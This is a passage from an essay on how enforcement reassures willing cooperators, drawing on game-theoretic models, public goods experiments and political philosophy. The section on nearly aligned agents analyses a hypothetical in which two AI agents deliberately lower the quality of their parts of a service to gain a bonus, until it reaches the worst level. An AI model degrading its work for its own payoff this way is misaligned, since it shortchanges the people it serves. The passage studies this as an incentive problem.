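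A fine that is slightly too small can be worse than none. In the 70 percent group, a fine of 2.2 leaves the willing agents cooperating and the opportunists defecting. False alarms reduce the willing agents' average payoff from 2.1 to 1.99, while the opportunists' average falls from 3.1 to 2.0. With a fine of 2.4, everyone cooperates and averages 2.88. The willing agents are then 0.78 better off than without enforcement, compared with 0.9 if there were no false alarms.

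These errors matter more when there are fewer opportunists. In a group that is more than 96 percent willing, false alarms reduce each willing agent's payoff more than the opportunists would. If the monitors wrongly reported a quarter of cooperators, the fine would have to exceed 4, and honest agents would lose more than 1 point a round on average. The willing agents in the 70 percent group would then be better off without enforcement.

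False alarms also complicate Rawls's picture of a penalty that nobody has to pay. If all 100 agents in a group complied, the monitors would still report about five each round. An agent that didn't know the error rate could easily take the resulting fines as evidence of cheating, which would undermine the reassurance the fines were supposed to provide.

Polinsky and Shavell generally treat fines as costless to society because they only move money from one person to another. If the group shares out the fines equally, honest agents get back on average what false alarms take from them, whereas a ban from the lake gives them nothing back. But Polinsky and Shavell also note that mistaken convictions discourage people from joining worthwhile activities. For example, a willing agent that could earn 2.9 elsewhere would leave a group that paid it 2.88.

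Monitoring less and fining more would save money, as the economist Gary Becker argued. If the monitors check one-fifth as often, they catch 10 percent of defections and wrongly report 1 percent of cooperators, and the fine has to exceed 11.1. Cooperators still lose about 0.11 a round on average, but one who is wrongly reported loses nearly four rounds' earnings at once. Polinsky and Shavell give two reasons to avoid such fines: people dislike the risk, and they may regard a very high fine as unfair.

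### Who has to know about the monitoring

An opportunist decides whether to defect based on how likely it thinks detection is. Polinsky and Shavell make this point about people, and add that people may take time to notice when an authority increases its checks. Secret monitoring therefore can't deter an opportunist. Suppose that the fine is 2.4 and monitors catch half of all defections, but an opportunist thinks they catch one in five. It expects defecting to add only 0.36 to its fines, so it defects. The monitors may catch it, but only after its partner has lost out.

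A fine can't reassure willing agents who don't know about it. Suppose that in the 40 percent group all the opportunists know about the fine and intend to cooperate, but the willing agents have never heard of it. They still expect 60 percent of the group to defect, so they hold back. To cooperate from the start, they need to know that the fine exists and believe that the opportunists know about it too.

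Prevention works without publicity. The gate at the lake stops an agent after its tenth ton, even if the agent didn't know about it. Secret monitoring can also help with prevention, for instance when a monitor notices a raid and cuts off the raider's access. Separately from deterrence, Polinsky and Shavell discuss removing offenders from positions where they can do harm, for example by taking away a driver's licence. Removal can work on people whom no threat would deter. But a willing agent that has stayed away from the lake for fear of raids will not return until it hears about the gate.

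### How a small doubt spreads

In the model so far, every willing agent has the same threshold, so the group can stay cooperative when 30 percent of its members are opportunists. If thresholds vary, far fewer opportunists can sometimes destroy cooperation. *Unravelling into war* (Schaefer and Sohn 2021) uses this idea to reconstruct Hobbes's argument that life without a government becomes a war.

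In the model, two people get $2 each if both cooperate and $1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $3 and the cooperator gets nothing. Most people in the model also dislike inequality, so they value an outcome at the money they receive minus α times the gap between the two amounts. Someone with an α of 1 who defects against a cooperator values the result at 3 − 3 = 0, compared with 2 if both cooperate.

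Under these payoffs, a person cooperates only if the other person's chance of cooperating is at least 1/2 + 1/(6α). Everyone needs better than even odds. The required chance is two-thirds for an α of 1, five-sixths for an α of 1/2, and certainty for an α of 1/3. People with an α below 1/3 never cooperate. They don't necessarily enjoy dominating others, and may even dislike inequality, but not enough to give up the extra dollar.

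Suppose that α is spread evenly between 0.2 and 1 across the population. One person in six has an α below 1/3 and will defect. Everyone can work this out, so they know that at most 83 percent will cooperate. People with an α below 1/2 need more than 83 percent of others to cooperate, so they defect as well. That leaves only 62.5 percent, and even a person with the highest α needs two-thirds of others to cooperate, so nobody does. Schaefer and Sohn stress that all this happens in people's reasoning before they act, so nobody has to meet a defector. If people could see each other's α, 69 percent of pairs could cooperate.

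Schaefer and Sohn also prove that when α is spread evenly up to 1, any share of people with α below 1/3, however small, leads to the same collapse. This depends heavily on where the range stops. If α is spread evenly from 0.2 to 2, about 7 percent of people never cooperate, but the unravelling can stop with 83 percent still cooperating. Schaefer and Sohn accept that some cooperation can survive with other distributions, and say their result roughly requires a population that is "not too altruistic". So whether a few opportunists ruin cooperation in a mixed population depends on how many willing members are close to giving up.

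Economists had already found this kind of contagion in arms races. In *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004), almost every country would prefer that nobody armed, but a very small share would arm regardless. Countries that are nearly as aggressive arm for fear of that small share, others arm for fear of them, and under some conditions an arms race becomes certain. Baliga and Sjöström contrast this with an earlier model by Andrew Kydd that had only two types of state, "greedy" ones and "security seekers". When greedy states were rare enough in that model, security seekers had no reason to arm. In *Conflict Games with Payoff Uncertainty*, a peaceful player may also fear that its opponent mistakes it for a hostile one.

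A light penalty can be enough to stop the unravelling. In Schaefer and Sohn's example with α between 0.2 and 1, the person most tempted to defect when everyone else cooperates gains only 40 cents from defecting. An expected fine slightly above 40 cents would make full cooperation stable, which supports Rawls's view that penalties need not be severe. But the fine would not move people out of full defection, because someone who expects the other to defect loses more than 40 cents by cooperating, so they would also need a reason to expect cooperation.

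Talking may provide a guarantee more easily. Baliga and Sjöström show that if countries that always arm are rare enough, non-binding messages that are free to send can reduce the chance of an arms race from 100% to almost zero. This is surprising because every country wants its rival to disarm, so every country seems to have a reason to send the same friendly message. In their solution, the most aggressive and the most peaceful countries do send it. The countries in between care most about matching what the rival does, so they send a hostile message, which makes the rival more likely to arm but lets them predict what it will do.

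This challenges the claim that only enforcement can protect willing cooperators, but only if opportunists are rare. Baliga and Sjöström themselves note that Hitler's government signed a naval accord with Britain in 1935 without intending to respect it.

### Agents that are nearly aligned

Fewer agents may also be willing to cooperate than we would expect from their goals. Conitzer and Oesterheld imagine two AI agents that each supply one part of a service. Each chooses a quality from 0 to 7 for its part, and the quality of the whole service is the lower of the two. People want the service's quality to be as high as possible. Each agent's payoff is that quality, plus a bonus of 4 if its own part is the worse one, or 2 if the parts are equal.

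If both agents choose 7, each gets 9. But an agent that lowers its part to 6 gets 6 + 4 = 10. The other agent then does better by choosing 5, and the same reasoning continues down to 0, where each gets 2. That is the game's only equilibrium, and it produces the worst possible service. Adding more quality levels can bring the agents' goals arbitrarily close to people's, but the only equilibrium is still 0. On a scale from 0 to 700, the bonus of 4 is tiny, yet an agent still gains 1 point by going one level below its partner instead of matching it.

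These agents care almost entirely about the right thing, but they are opportunists in this game because each would deliver slightly less than its partner even if certain that the partner would deliver 7. Reassurance alone would not change that, so enforcement has to give them a motive to deliver 7. An expected penalty above 1 for any quality below 7 would keep both agents at 7 once they were there, but the penalty would have to exceed 3 to make 7 the best choice whatever the other agent did. Either penalty on each agent would also protect the other.

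Conitzer and Oesterheld's game is a version of the Traveler's Dilemma, which economists have tested on people. *Virtual Observability in Sequential Play* (2025) notes that people often don't behave as the equilibrium predicts. This may be because most people don't follow chains of reasoning as long as the ones in these models.

AI agents may keep cooperating longer than people do, though the evidence is mixed. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, had small open models from the Qwen 2.5 family play a ten-round game in which four players contribute to a shared pot. People's contributions fall over the rounds. The models' contributions stayed level or rose, and the models didn't defect in the last round even when the instructions told them it was the last. But Teo also cites a test of 25 models by Affonso (2026) in which models did switch to defection in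 the last round.

He also cites a study by Alekseenko and colleagues (2025) of a game in which players choose a number between 0 and 100, trying to guess two-thirds of the average choice. Reasoning all the way through leads to 0. People guessed about 37 and leading models about 18. If a player starts from 50 and takes two-thirds at each step, 18 falls between two and three steps of reasoning. Cooperation in Schaefer and Sohn's example collapses after three steps, though the games are different, so the comparison is rough. If more capable models reason further, a group of them could stop cooperating over a doubt that a group of people would overlook.

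## What experiments on people show about enforcement and willing cooperation

Hart thought it obvious that most people keep rules willingly, and Schauer doubted it, but neither had measurements. Economists and psychologists have tried to measure this, mostly with public goods games. In these games, each player receives some money and decides how much to put into a shared pot. The experimenter enlarges the pot and divides it equally among all the players, including those who put in nothing. Each player keeps the most money by contributing nothing, but everyone does better if all contribute than if none do, so in money terms the game is a prisoner's dilemma with several players.

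### How many people cooperate if others do

An ordinary public goods game shows how much a person gives, but not whether she would have given less if she had expected less from the others. In *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001) therefore asked people to commit to how much they would give for each average contribution the others might make. They recruited 44 students at the University of Zurich, divided them into groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens. Each token put in the pot paid 0.4 tokens to every member of the group, so the contributor lost 0.6 tokens while the other three gained 1.2 in total.

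Each student made an ordinary contribution and also filled in a table showing what she would give for each average contribution the other three might make, from 0 to 20 tokens. The experimenters then picked one member of each group at random and used her table to set her contribution, so careless answers could cost real money. The students knew they would play only once, so nobody had a reason to build a reputation.

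Half of the students (22) gave more when the others gave more. Another 13 wrote zero in every row. Six roughly matched the others up to 10 tokens, then gave less as the others gave more. One offered a single token whatever the others did, and two followed no clear pattern. In this report's terms, about half were conditional cooperators and nearly a third were opportunists. Hardly anyone would give generously regardless of the others. So a guarantee would change what most willing people do, as well as spare them a loss.

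Forty-four students are a small sample, but later work found a similar pattern. Thöni and Volk (2018) reviewed replications of the experiment and found that about 60 percent of participants were conditional cooperators and about 20 percent were free riders.

The conditional cooperators in Zurich also tended to give a little less than the others. Only four of them matched the others exactly, and only about 12 percent of the entries in the conditional cooperators' tables were above the others' average. Fischbacher and colleagues use this to explain why contributions almost always start at a moderate level and then decline when groups play repeatedly.

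This can happen quickly. Suppose a group has one opportunist, who never gives anything, and three members who each give whatever the others gave on average in the previous round. If the three start with 10 tokens, each sees the others give 6.7 on average and gives that much in the next round. Their contributions fall by a third every round and are below half a token by the tenth. In Schaefer and Sohn's model, cooperation collapsed because people reasoned about each other in advance. Here it collapses without such reasoning, because three people who would happily have kept giving 10 tokens react to what they see. If they also give slightly less than the others' average, as most of the Zurich students did, cooperation declines even without the opportunist, though more slowly.

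### Adding punishment

In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (1999) let players see what each group member had contributed and then pay to reduce another member's earnings. Players punished free riders heavily, even though it cost them money and brought no material benefit. The further a player fell below the group's standard, the more the others punished that player.

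In the version published in 2000, players whose groups changed every round contributed about 19 percent of their tokens without punishment and about 58 percent with it. In groups that stayed together, the figures were about 38 and 85 percent.

*The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions* (Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach, 2006) tested whether people would choose a system with sanctions if they could avoid it. In the experiment, 84 people played for 30 rounds and decided before each round whether to join a group with sanctions or one without. Only about a third chose sanctions at first. By the end, nearly everyone had moved to the group with sanctions, where members contributed almost everything they had.

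Some of the people who moved to the sanctioning group were probably willing cooperators looking for protection, but opportunists may have moved too. In the model in the previous section, opportunists also preferred enforcement once there were too few willing agents to exploit, and an opportunist in a group where nobody contributes is in much the same position. Members of the sanctioning group could also reward each other, which may have attracted some people.

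Neither experiment separates the motive role from the guarantee role, because everyone in a group with punishment could be punished. A player might contribute more because she fears a penalty, or because she expects the others to fear one. Over several rounds the two effects also reinforce each other, since a player who fears a penalty gives more, and a conditional cooperator who sees this gives more too.

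### Changing only the threat to others

In *Punishing free riders*, Shinada and Yamagishi (2007) designed an experiment to separate the direct and indirect effects of punishment, which correspond to the motive role and the guarantee role. They trace the idea of the indirect effect to Hobbes.

In the first study, 157 first-year students at Hokkaido University in Japan played a single anonymous game in groups of three. Each had 800 yen and chose how much to give away. Each of the other two players received the full amount given, so a gift of 100 yen gave them 200 yen in total. If all three gave everything, each ended up with 1,600 yen, and if nobody gave anything, each kept 800.

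Each student played under one of three sets of rules. Some heard nothing about penalties. Others learned that they might lose money if they gave less than the full 800 yen, that they had been picked at random as the only member of their group who could be penalized, and that the other two did not know penalties existed. The rest learned that all three members could be penalized. The penalty was half of whatever the player had kept, and players who gave less were more likely to receive it. The other members' choices did not affect a player's chance of a penalty.

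A student who was liable alone therefore faced the same threat as a student in a group where everyone was liable. The only difference was whether the other two players were liable too. If students responded only to fear of their own punishment, both would give the same amount.

| Who was liable to punishment | Average gift, first study (yen) | Average gift, second study (yen) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 240 | 238 |
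| Only the participant | 346 | 324 |
| All three players | 435 | 414 |

In the first study, being liable raised the average gift by 106 yen, and knowing that the others were liable too raised it by another 90 yen. Nearly half of the total effect of enforcement came from knowing that other people also faced the threat.

The penalty was also weak. A student who kept back 100 yen could lose at most 50, so someone who cared only about money should have given nothing, even if they were certain to be penalised. (The students did not know the odds. When all three could be penalised, the experimenters penalised one in five of those who gave less than everything.) The opportunists in the model ignore any penalty smaller than their gain. Shinada and Yamagishi suggest that people may also respond to what punishment means socially, as a sign that others expect them to contribute.

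After the game, students estimated what the other two had given. The average guess was 401 yen when all were liable, 329 when only the student was, and 274 when nobody was. A guarantee that others will give should produce the first gap, but the second is harder to explain because the other players faced no threat in either case. Shinada and Yamagishi think students who had given more themselves assumed others had too, which makes the guesses weaker evidence than the gifts.

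The second study, with 144 students, let the players do the punishing. Each could spend up to 200 yen from a separate fee, and every yen spent took two yen from another player. The instructions described this as "reducing" earnings, never as punishment. The averages were almost the same as in the first study, but the statistical support was weaker. The increase due to the others' liability had a p-value of 0.038 in the first study and 0.087 in the second, which is above the 0.05 cutoff researchers usually require before they trust a difference. Combining the two studies, with more weight on the more precise one, gives an increase of about 90 yen, with a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly 25 to 155. The guarantee effect is probably real, but its size is quite uncertain.

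Some of the 90 yen difference may come from resentment rather than reassurance. Students who were liable alone knew that chance had singled them out while the others could keep their money without being punished. If they resented this, they may have given less than they would have under a fair rule.

### The players who were exempt

The exemption test described earlier instead requires a person who faces no threat but knows that others do. The second study included such people, though only to fill its groups. In groups with one liable player, the other two were exempt and knew that the third was liable.

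The guarantee raised these exempt players' expectations of their groups but not, on average, the amount they gave themselves. Those who had the power to punish guessed that the other two would give 326 yen on average, and those without it guessed 314, compared with 236 among players in groups without punishment. They gave 270 and 198 yen respectively, which averages to about the 238 yen that people gave without any punishment.

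Shinada and Yamagishi offer two explanations. The exempt players knew that one of the other two players was also exempt, and one likely free rider may have been enough to discourage them from cooperating. Or reassurance about others may only strengthen the effect of a threat that a person already faces, and have no effect alone. If the second explanation is right, an enforcer who exempted willing cooperators could not expect them to cooperate just because others faced punishment.

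An experiment by Eek and colleagues (2002), which Shinada and Yamagishi discuss, gives some support to the more hopeful explanation. People in groups of five cooperated more when one other member faced a penalty larger than the gain from defecting, but not when the penalty was smaller than the gain. This suggests that a guarantee can work without threatening the person it reassures, if the threat to others is strong enough to rely on. The same condition applied to the exempt agents in the model.

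The second study also allows a rough check on whether enforcement was worth its cost. When everyone could be punished, the additional giving was worth 177 yen per player. Players each spent 23 yen on punishing and lost 46 yen to punishment, leaving a net gain of 108 yen. When only one player could be punished, the net gain was 19 yen. The cost for each player who could be punished was about the same in both cases, but the net gain was more than five times as large when everyone could be punished, because the threat to each player also reassured the others.

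Some of that punishment hit the wrong people. Of the players who had given less than their potential punisher, 39 percent lost money, but so did 18 percent of those who had given more. Unlike the monitors in the model, whose false alarms were honest mistakes, these punishers knew exactly what their targets had given.

### Taxpayers and farmers

The closest counterpart to these results outside the laboratory is what the political scientist Margaret Levi called "quasi-voluntary compliance". In *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988), a study of taxation from the Roman Republic to twentieth-century Australia, she applied the term to people who pay tax by choice while the state is prepared to coerce those who do not. Levi argued that taxpayers pay by choice only if they are confident that the government and other taxpayers will keep their sides of the bargain. Coercing evaders supports confidence in other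 taxpayers, but audits cannot create confidence in the government, because that depends on what the government does with the money.

Elinor Ostrom adopted Levi's term in *Governing the Commons* (1990), a comparison of irrigation systems, pastures, forests and fisheries that local users had managed with varying success. She found that users of long-lived systems in effect promised to keep the rules as long as most of the others did, and that monitoring let them check whether the others were doing so. In some Spanish irrigation systems, farmers drew water in turn, and the farmer next in line had a strong reason to watch the one ahead of him. Watching took almost no effort. It deterred the other farmer from running over time, and it also let the watcher see that people were generally keeping to their turns.

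Many of the penalties in these systems were small, at least for a first breach. That fits Rawls's view that sanctions need not be severe if their main task is reassurance. And because Ostrom's farmers did much of the checking themselves, they could tell whether a lack of fines meant that people were honest. (Whether users can do without a central enforcer altogether is a separate question.)

This evidence is about real livelihoods rather than 800 yen, but it is less conclusive about causes than the Hokkaido experiments because nobody assigned monitors to villages at random. Farmers who already trusted each other may have found it easier to set up monitoring. A well-monitored farmer who keeps to his turn could also be doing so because he is reassured, afraid, or both.

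### When enforcement weakens good will

All of this assumes that people who are willing to cooperate stay willing once someone monitors them. Crowding out occurs when fines, surveillance or control weaken that willingness.

The best-known case is Gneezy and Rustichini's *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), a study of day-care centres in Haifa. Parents sometimes collected their children late, and a teacher had to stay behind. In six of ten centres, the researchers introduced a fine of 10 shekels for arriving more than ten minutes late. Late arrivals eventually about doubled. When the centres dropped the fine some weeks later, parents continued to come late as often as they had under the fine. The usual explanation, reflected in the title, is that parents who had felt they owed it to the teacher to be punctual now felt they could buy the extra time at a low price.

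In *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006), Falk and Kosfeld found a similar reaction to a measure that punished nobody. One player, the agent, had 120 points, and every point he gave up was worth two to another player, the principal. Before the agent chose how much to give, the principal could require at least 10 points or set no minimum. Agents with no minimum gave about 23 points on average, and those with one gave about 17.5. Many seem to have taken the minimum as a sign of distrust and given little more than they had to. The minimum is a form of prevention, like the gate at the lake, but it can still affect how much more the agent is willing to give.

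The effect was smaller in replications. Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2011), in *Hidden costs of control*, repeated the experiment four times with 476 people. They largely confirmed that control had a hidden cost, but it was usually too small to cancel the benefit of the minimum. They then paid another 228 people a flat fee, so that their choices did not affect anyone's pay, and the hidden costs clearly outweighed the benefits. People may feel or express more resentment of control when acting on it doesn't reduce their pay, which is a reason for caution about surveys on the subject.

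Some apparent crowding out may also be due to the behavior of the people who set the incentives. In gift-exchange experiments, an employer offers a wage and a worker then chooses how hard to work, usually working harder for a better wage. According to *Incentives crowd out voluntary cooperation*, explicit incentives reduced voluntary effort in these games mostly because employers who used them offered lower wages. Workers still responded to better wages with more effort, much as they did without the incentives.

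These experiments count less against monitoring as a guarantee than people often suppose, because neither included a willing cooperator whom the fine or the minimum could have protected. A parent who arrives on time loses nothing when another parent is late, and Falk and Kosfeld's agent has no fellow agents. The studies show that enforcement can damage the motives of the people it applies to, which is a reason against using it, but they do not test whether enforcement reassures anyone.

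### Trust in other people's motives

Experiments by the Dutch psychologist Laetitia Mulder and others bear more directly on the guarantee itself. In *Undermining trust and cooperation* (2006), Mulder, van Dijk and colleagues argue that sanctions can make people think others cooperate only out of self-interest. To test this, they had some participants play under a sanctioning system and then removed it. Those participants trusted their group members less than participants who had never had a sanctioning system. Where trust had been high to begin with, the sanction also undermined cooperation.

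This need not contradict the Hokkaido results, where people expected more from others who were liable to punishment, because expecting someone to cooperate is different from believing that he wants to. Suppose my neighbour pays his tax every year under the threat of an audit. I can be very confident that he will pay next year without knowing whether he would pay if there were no threat. While the audits continue, I don't need to know. If they stop, I do, and I have had no chance to find out during the years he was audited.

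Experiments in which sanctions end fit this account. In two experiments by Chen, Pillutla and Yao (2009), cooperation fell significantly after groups lost their rewards and punishments. A moral appeal raised cooperation just as much as sanctions had, and the improvement was more likely to last. Their analysis links the difference to how much people trusted others to cooperate. *The effect of feedback on support for a sanctioning system* (Mulder, van Dijk and colleagues, 2005) reports that groups that already had sanctions were more pessimistic about achieving a good collective result and strongly supported keeping the sanctions, whatever feedback they received. The paper concludes that installing a sanctioning system can create the need for it.

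In the previous section's model, the group that was 70 percent willing could manage without enforcement. Suppose that years of enforcement turn 25 of every 100 agents in that group from willing cooperators into opportunists. As long as the fines continue and the monitors make no mistakes, everyone still gets 3 and nobody notices the change. If the fines then stop, the 45 percent who are still willing are too few to keep the group cooperating, and everyone gets 1.

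In Stagnaro, Arechar and Rand (2017), however, people played a public goods game with or without central punishment and were then given money they could share with a stranger. Those who had played with punishment shared more. Living under effective rules may build a habit of cooperating, even if it also leads people to attribute others' good behaviour to the rules.

### The overall effect

*Reward, Punishment, and Cooperation* (Balliet, Mulder and Van Lange, 2011) combined 187 results from 76 papers, measuring effects in standard deviations so that experiments with different stakes could be compared. On average, punishment raised cooperation by 0.70 standard deviations and rewards raised it by 0.51, a difference small enough to be due to chance. By the same measure, making everyone liable to punishment raised contributions by about 0.9 in Shinada and Yamagishi's first study and about 0.7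 in their second, so their results are not unusual.

*Institutions and Cooperation* (Jin, Spadaro and Balliet, 2024) is a newer and far larger analysis, covering six decades of prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games with 229,528 participants. Jin and colleagues examined nine features of the games and found that sanctions and communication between players increased cooperation the most.

These averages make it unlikely that crowding out usually outweighs the benefits of enforcement while the enforcement lasts. They are weaker evidence about motives, or about what happens later, because the typical experiment compares a group under sanctions with a group that has none. They also don't settle whether enforcement is worth having. Balliet and colleagues caution that incentives can raise cooperation and still be inefficient once a group has paid for monitoring and for the incentives themselves.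 The strong effect of communication casts doubt on the claim that no cheaper measure would protect willing cooperators as well as enforcement does. Communication costs little, and in some groups it may give conditional cooperators most of the assurance they need.

### What tips the balance

Small penalties can increase cooperation, as they did in Hokkaido, where the penalties were smaller than the gain from defecting. But the day-care fine was also small and backfired, and in Eek's experiment only penalties larger than the gain reassured other people. The size of a penalty seems to matter most to people who are working out whether they would gain by defecting, and to anyone whose trust depends on those people. It matters less to people who take even a mild penalty as a reminder of what the group expects.

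A penalty also has to cover the ways people can actually defect. In *When sanctions fail to increase cooperation in social dilemmas*, Mulder, van Dijk and colleagues (2006) gave participants a second way to defect that the sanction did not punish. The sanction could then leave the group worse off than having none, particularly when people did not expect others to cooperate. A penalty for overfishing does little to reassure a willing cooperator if everyone knows that the same people can pollute the lake without being punished.

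Balliet and colleagues found no difference in effectiveness between punishment by an authority and punishment by fellow players. They had predicted that an authority's punishment would work less well, because people tend to suspect the powerful of serving themselves. They also found that incentives worked better when whoever administered them had to pay to do so. They reason that someone who gives up money to punish a free rider is more likely to have the group's interest at heart. Falk and Kosfeld's principal is in nearly the opposite position, since she pays nothing to impose the minimum and keeps whatever it brings in.

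Her choice is also personal, because she decides that this particular agent needs controlling. *Hidden Costs of Control Under Aligned Monetary Incentives* reports that control does less damage when it works through impersonal rules. A rule that applies to everyone accuses nobody in particular, and it is also the kind of rule that can reassure people about each other. Monitoring only the members who look suspicious might be cheaper, but it would insult them if they were honest and tell the others little about everyone else. (Whether an AI agent reacts to distrust at all is a question for experiments on AI agents.)

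Finally, it matters whether members have reason to worry about opportunists. If they are fairly sure the group has none, a new sanction offers protection they did not think they needed and may suggest that there are opportunists after all. That would explain why sanctions undermined cooperation in Mulder's experiment when trust was high. Members who have already watched contributions fall welcome the same sanction, as did the people who left the sanction-free group in Gürerk's experiment.

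Sanctions can still help where trust is high. Balliet and Van Lange (2013), in *Trust, Punishment, and Cooperation Across 18 Societies*, found that punishment increased cooperation more in societies where people generally trust one another. People there may be more confident that punishers will target free riders and leave contributors alone. If so, a guarantee works partly because people trust whoever enforces it, as Levi also concluded about taxpayers.

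## Whether the guarantee must come from a central enforcer

Even if willing cooperators need a guarantee, one body may not have to provide all of it. Players in the experiments above often punished free riders themselves, and Hobbes warned the Fool about his allies rather than a sovereign. But Hobbes and Rawls both concluded that a large society needs a central enforcer, a single body with authority to monitor and sanction everyone in it.

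Enforcing a rule means deciding what it requires, noticing possible breaches, judging whether they were breaches, and imposing a penalty. A state usually does all of this, but a group can divide the work. For example, the owner of the lake could set the quota and settle disputes, while the agents watch one another's catches and shut out anyone who takes too much.

### When everyone may punish

The English philosopher John Locke thought better of people than Hobbes did. According to Cato Unbound's *Kant's Hobbesian Side* (2016), he believed that they could recognise the moral law and act on it without a government. He still wanted a government because, as he argued in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), everyone in the state of nature has the right to punish offenders, so people judge their own cases. They go easy on themselves and their friends, and anger makes them punish others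 too harshly.

The problem would remain even without the bias. Suppose one farmer honestly believes he delivered good grain, and the other honestly believes it was damp. Ripstein's *Force and Freedom* (2009) explains the philosopher Immanuel Kant's view that neither has to defer to the other's judgment unless there are institutions with the authority to settle the matter. A private association cannot supply that authority, because it has only the powers its members give it.

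Disagreements of this kind can turn into feuds. Two neighbours might play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, each copying the other's last move. If one wrongly believes the other has defected and defects in response, the other will see an unprovoked defection and defect in the next round, just as the first goes back to cooperating. From then on they take turns defecting, and each averages 2 points a round instead of 3, though neither wanted to exploit the other. Real people retaliate too. In *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games*, Nikiforakis (2008) let players punish those who had punished them. Players then punished free riders less, and contributions fell.

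Punishing also takes effort or money, while everyone shares the benefit, so each person would rather leave it to somebody else. Economists call this second-order free riding. Suppose a member of the 100-agent group in the earlier model can give up 1 point to make one opportunist cooperate in the next round. Whoever meets that opportunist gains 3 points, but the punisher has only a 1 in 99 chance of being that agent, so her expected gain is 0.03 points. The opportunist would have to keep cooperating for 33 rounds before she broke even.

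One remedy is to punish people who fail to punish. The political scientist Robert Axelrod simulated this in *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* (1986). When agents could punish only defectors, the willingness to punish eventually died out and defection spread. When they could also punish agents who had failed to punish a defector, the norm survived. But Galán and Izquierdo (2005) rebuilt the simulation and found that running it for longer or slightly changing its parameters could reverse these results.

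A central enforcer deals with all of these difficulties. Its rulings end disputes, the people it punishes cannot easily retaliate, and it can make everyone help pay for it. This is a strong case, but free-riding on others' punishment is less of a problem among people than self-interest alone would predict. Players in Fehr and Gächter's experiments paid to punish even when they would never meet the offender again.

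### Raz's angels

Two thought experiments are about what would be left for a central authority to do if everyone's motives were good. In one, from *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz imagined rational beings who have more than enough reason to obey the law whether or not it carries sanctions. Philosophers call this the "society of angels", although *From Angels to Humans* (Miotto, 2020) points out that Raz mentioned angels only as a comparison.

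The angels in Lukina's *Angels, Demons, Us* pursue their own interests when they think it right to do so, and they can make mistakes. They need a legislature because they disagree about values and policies, and courts to settle what the rules mean and choose a solution when the law allows several. They also need rules about compensation, because even a well-meaning angel can misread a map and fish in a closed part of the lake. The others then have to find out who did it, so, like Hobbes's willing cooperators, they would have a use for records.

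Raz's case separates authority from sanctions, since a group can need somebody to decide what counts as a breach without needing anybody to penalise it. Raz called law without sanctions "humanly impossible but logically possible". Schauer and the philosopher Kenneth Himma doubt that a society so unlike ours reveals much about law. Miotto replies that even ordinary human legal systems need not be coercive and should try to do without coercion.

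The example of the angels is less useful for deciding whether willing people need sanctions to guarantee that others will cooperate. The legal philosopher John Finnis thinks that penalties for free riders assure a willing collaborator that he is not "a mere sucker or fall-guy". Lukina does not apply this to angels, because angels never free-ride. But an angel who would keep the rules only if the others did would need to know that the others were angels too. Rawls's citizens still suspect one another even though they, like the angels, are just.

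Brennan and Freiman (2022), in *Why not anarchism?*, answer that it would be strange if everybody in a society were fully just and nobody noticed. People don't need superhuman powers of observation to know that everyone else is mortal. The answer is convincing for a society that has long been just, but less so for strangers meeting for the first time, or for people who have always lived under penalties and so have never seen how others would act without them.

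### Kavka's perfect people

In *Why Even Morally Perfect People Would Need Government*, Gregory Kavka (1995) argued that perfect people would need penalties as well as authority. He was responding to James Madison, who helped draft the American constitution and wrote, "If men were angels, no government would be necessary." Kavka replied that people with faultless motives can still disagree about what is right.

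Most of Kavka's angels prefer to settle disagreements by discussion and compromise. But an angel may care about some principle more than about compromise, and accept a settlement only on her own terms. According to Brennan and Freiman, Kavka expects such an "uncompromiser" to get her way each time she meets a compromiser. He expects others to see that refusing to compromise works and start doing it themselves, until everyone is in disputes that nobody will settle.

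Whether this happens depends on how bad deadlock is. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs from earlier, and compromise in place of cooperation, an uncompromiser always gets 1 point more than a compromiser, so her strategy spreads to everybody. If deadlock instead costs each side 1 point rather than bringing each 1, it is worse than giving way. Refusing to compromise then pays only until half the angels do it, and the other half could go on compromising. Kavka also considers angels who fight back. "Avengers" resemble the grudgers in Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene*, who stop helping anyone who has failed to help them. "Guardians" ostracise wrongdoers even when they were not the victims. Kavka doubts that guardians solve the problem, and notes that one model of such third-party sanctions relies on quite restrictive assumptions.

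In Kavka's view, government helps partly by threatening people who refuse to settle. It also lets an angel accept a compromise knowing that the other side will have to keep to it, so she will get the parts she wanted as well as those she didn't. Government again provides a guarantee, but here it is between people who disagree about what is right rather than about who gets more fish.

Brennan and Freiman object that anyone who tramples on others to get her way is not morally perfect. They also argue that a state would not stop her. If the losing side in a dispute would accept the result of an election, it should accept a private arbitrator's ruling too. If it wouldn't, the election gives it something new to fight over, and the most zealous angels have the most reason to try to seize the state.

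Kavka had answered the point about arbitration in a footnote. He argued that if angels obey the arbitrator voluntarily, those with stronger commitments will disobey when enough is at stake, and that if somebody forces them to obey, the arrangement amounts to a government. This leaves out the possibility that the other angels refuse to deal with anyone who defies the arbitrator. Defiance would then be penalized, but no single body would impose the penalty. The arrangement would therefore not be a government in the sense at issue, which requires a claim to a monopoly on legitimate coercion.

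Raz's angels accept a ruling they think mistaken, while some of Kavka's do not. Raz shows that people with good motives still need an authority, and Kavka gives a reason to think they may also need sanctions to back it. Neither shows that the body that settles disputes must also carry out the punishment.

### Punishment from many hands

Monitoring is easiest to share when the people who do it benefit from doing it. In Ostrom's Spanish irrigation systems, this largely solved the problem of who would do the monitoring. But the farmers there still lived under a state. One of Ostrom's conditions for success was that outside governments did not challenge users' right to make their own rules, and some of her groups also hired guards.

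In *Community, Anarchy and Liberty* (1982), the political theorist Michael Taylor argued that a community can keep order without a state. He defined a community as a group whose members share beliefs and values, deal with each other directly and in many areas of life, and help one another in turn. Its sanctions include gossip, ridicule and the withdrawal of help. A fisherman who cheats there may also need his neighbours' help at harvest time or when he is ill, and he can lose that help too. Most of these sanctions are easy for the neighbours to impose, partly because some people enjoy gossip.

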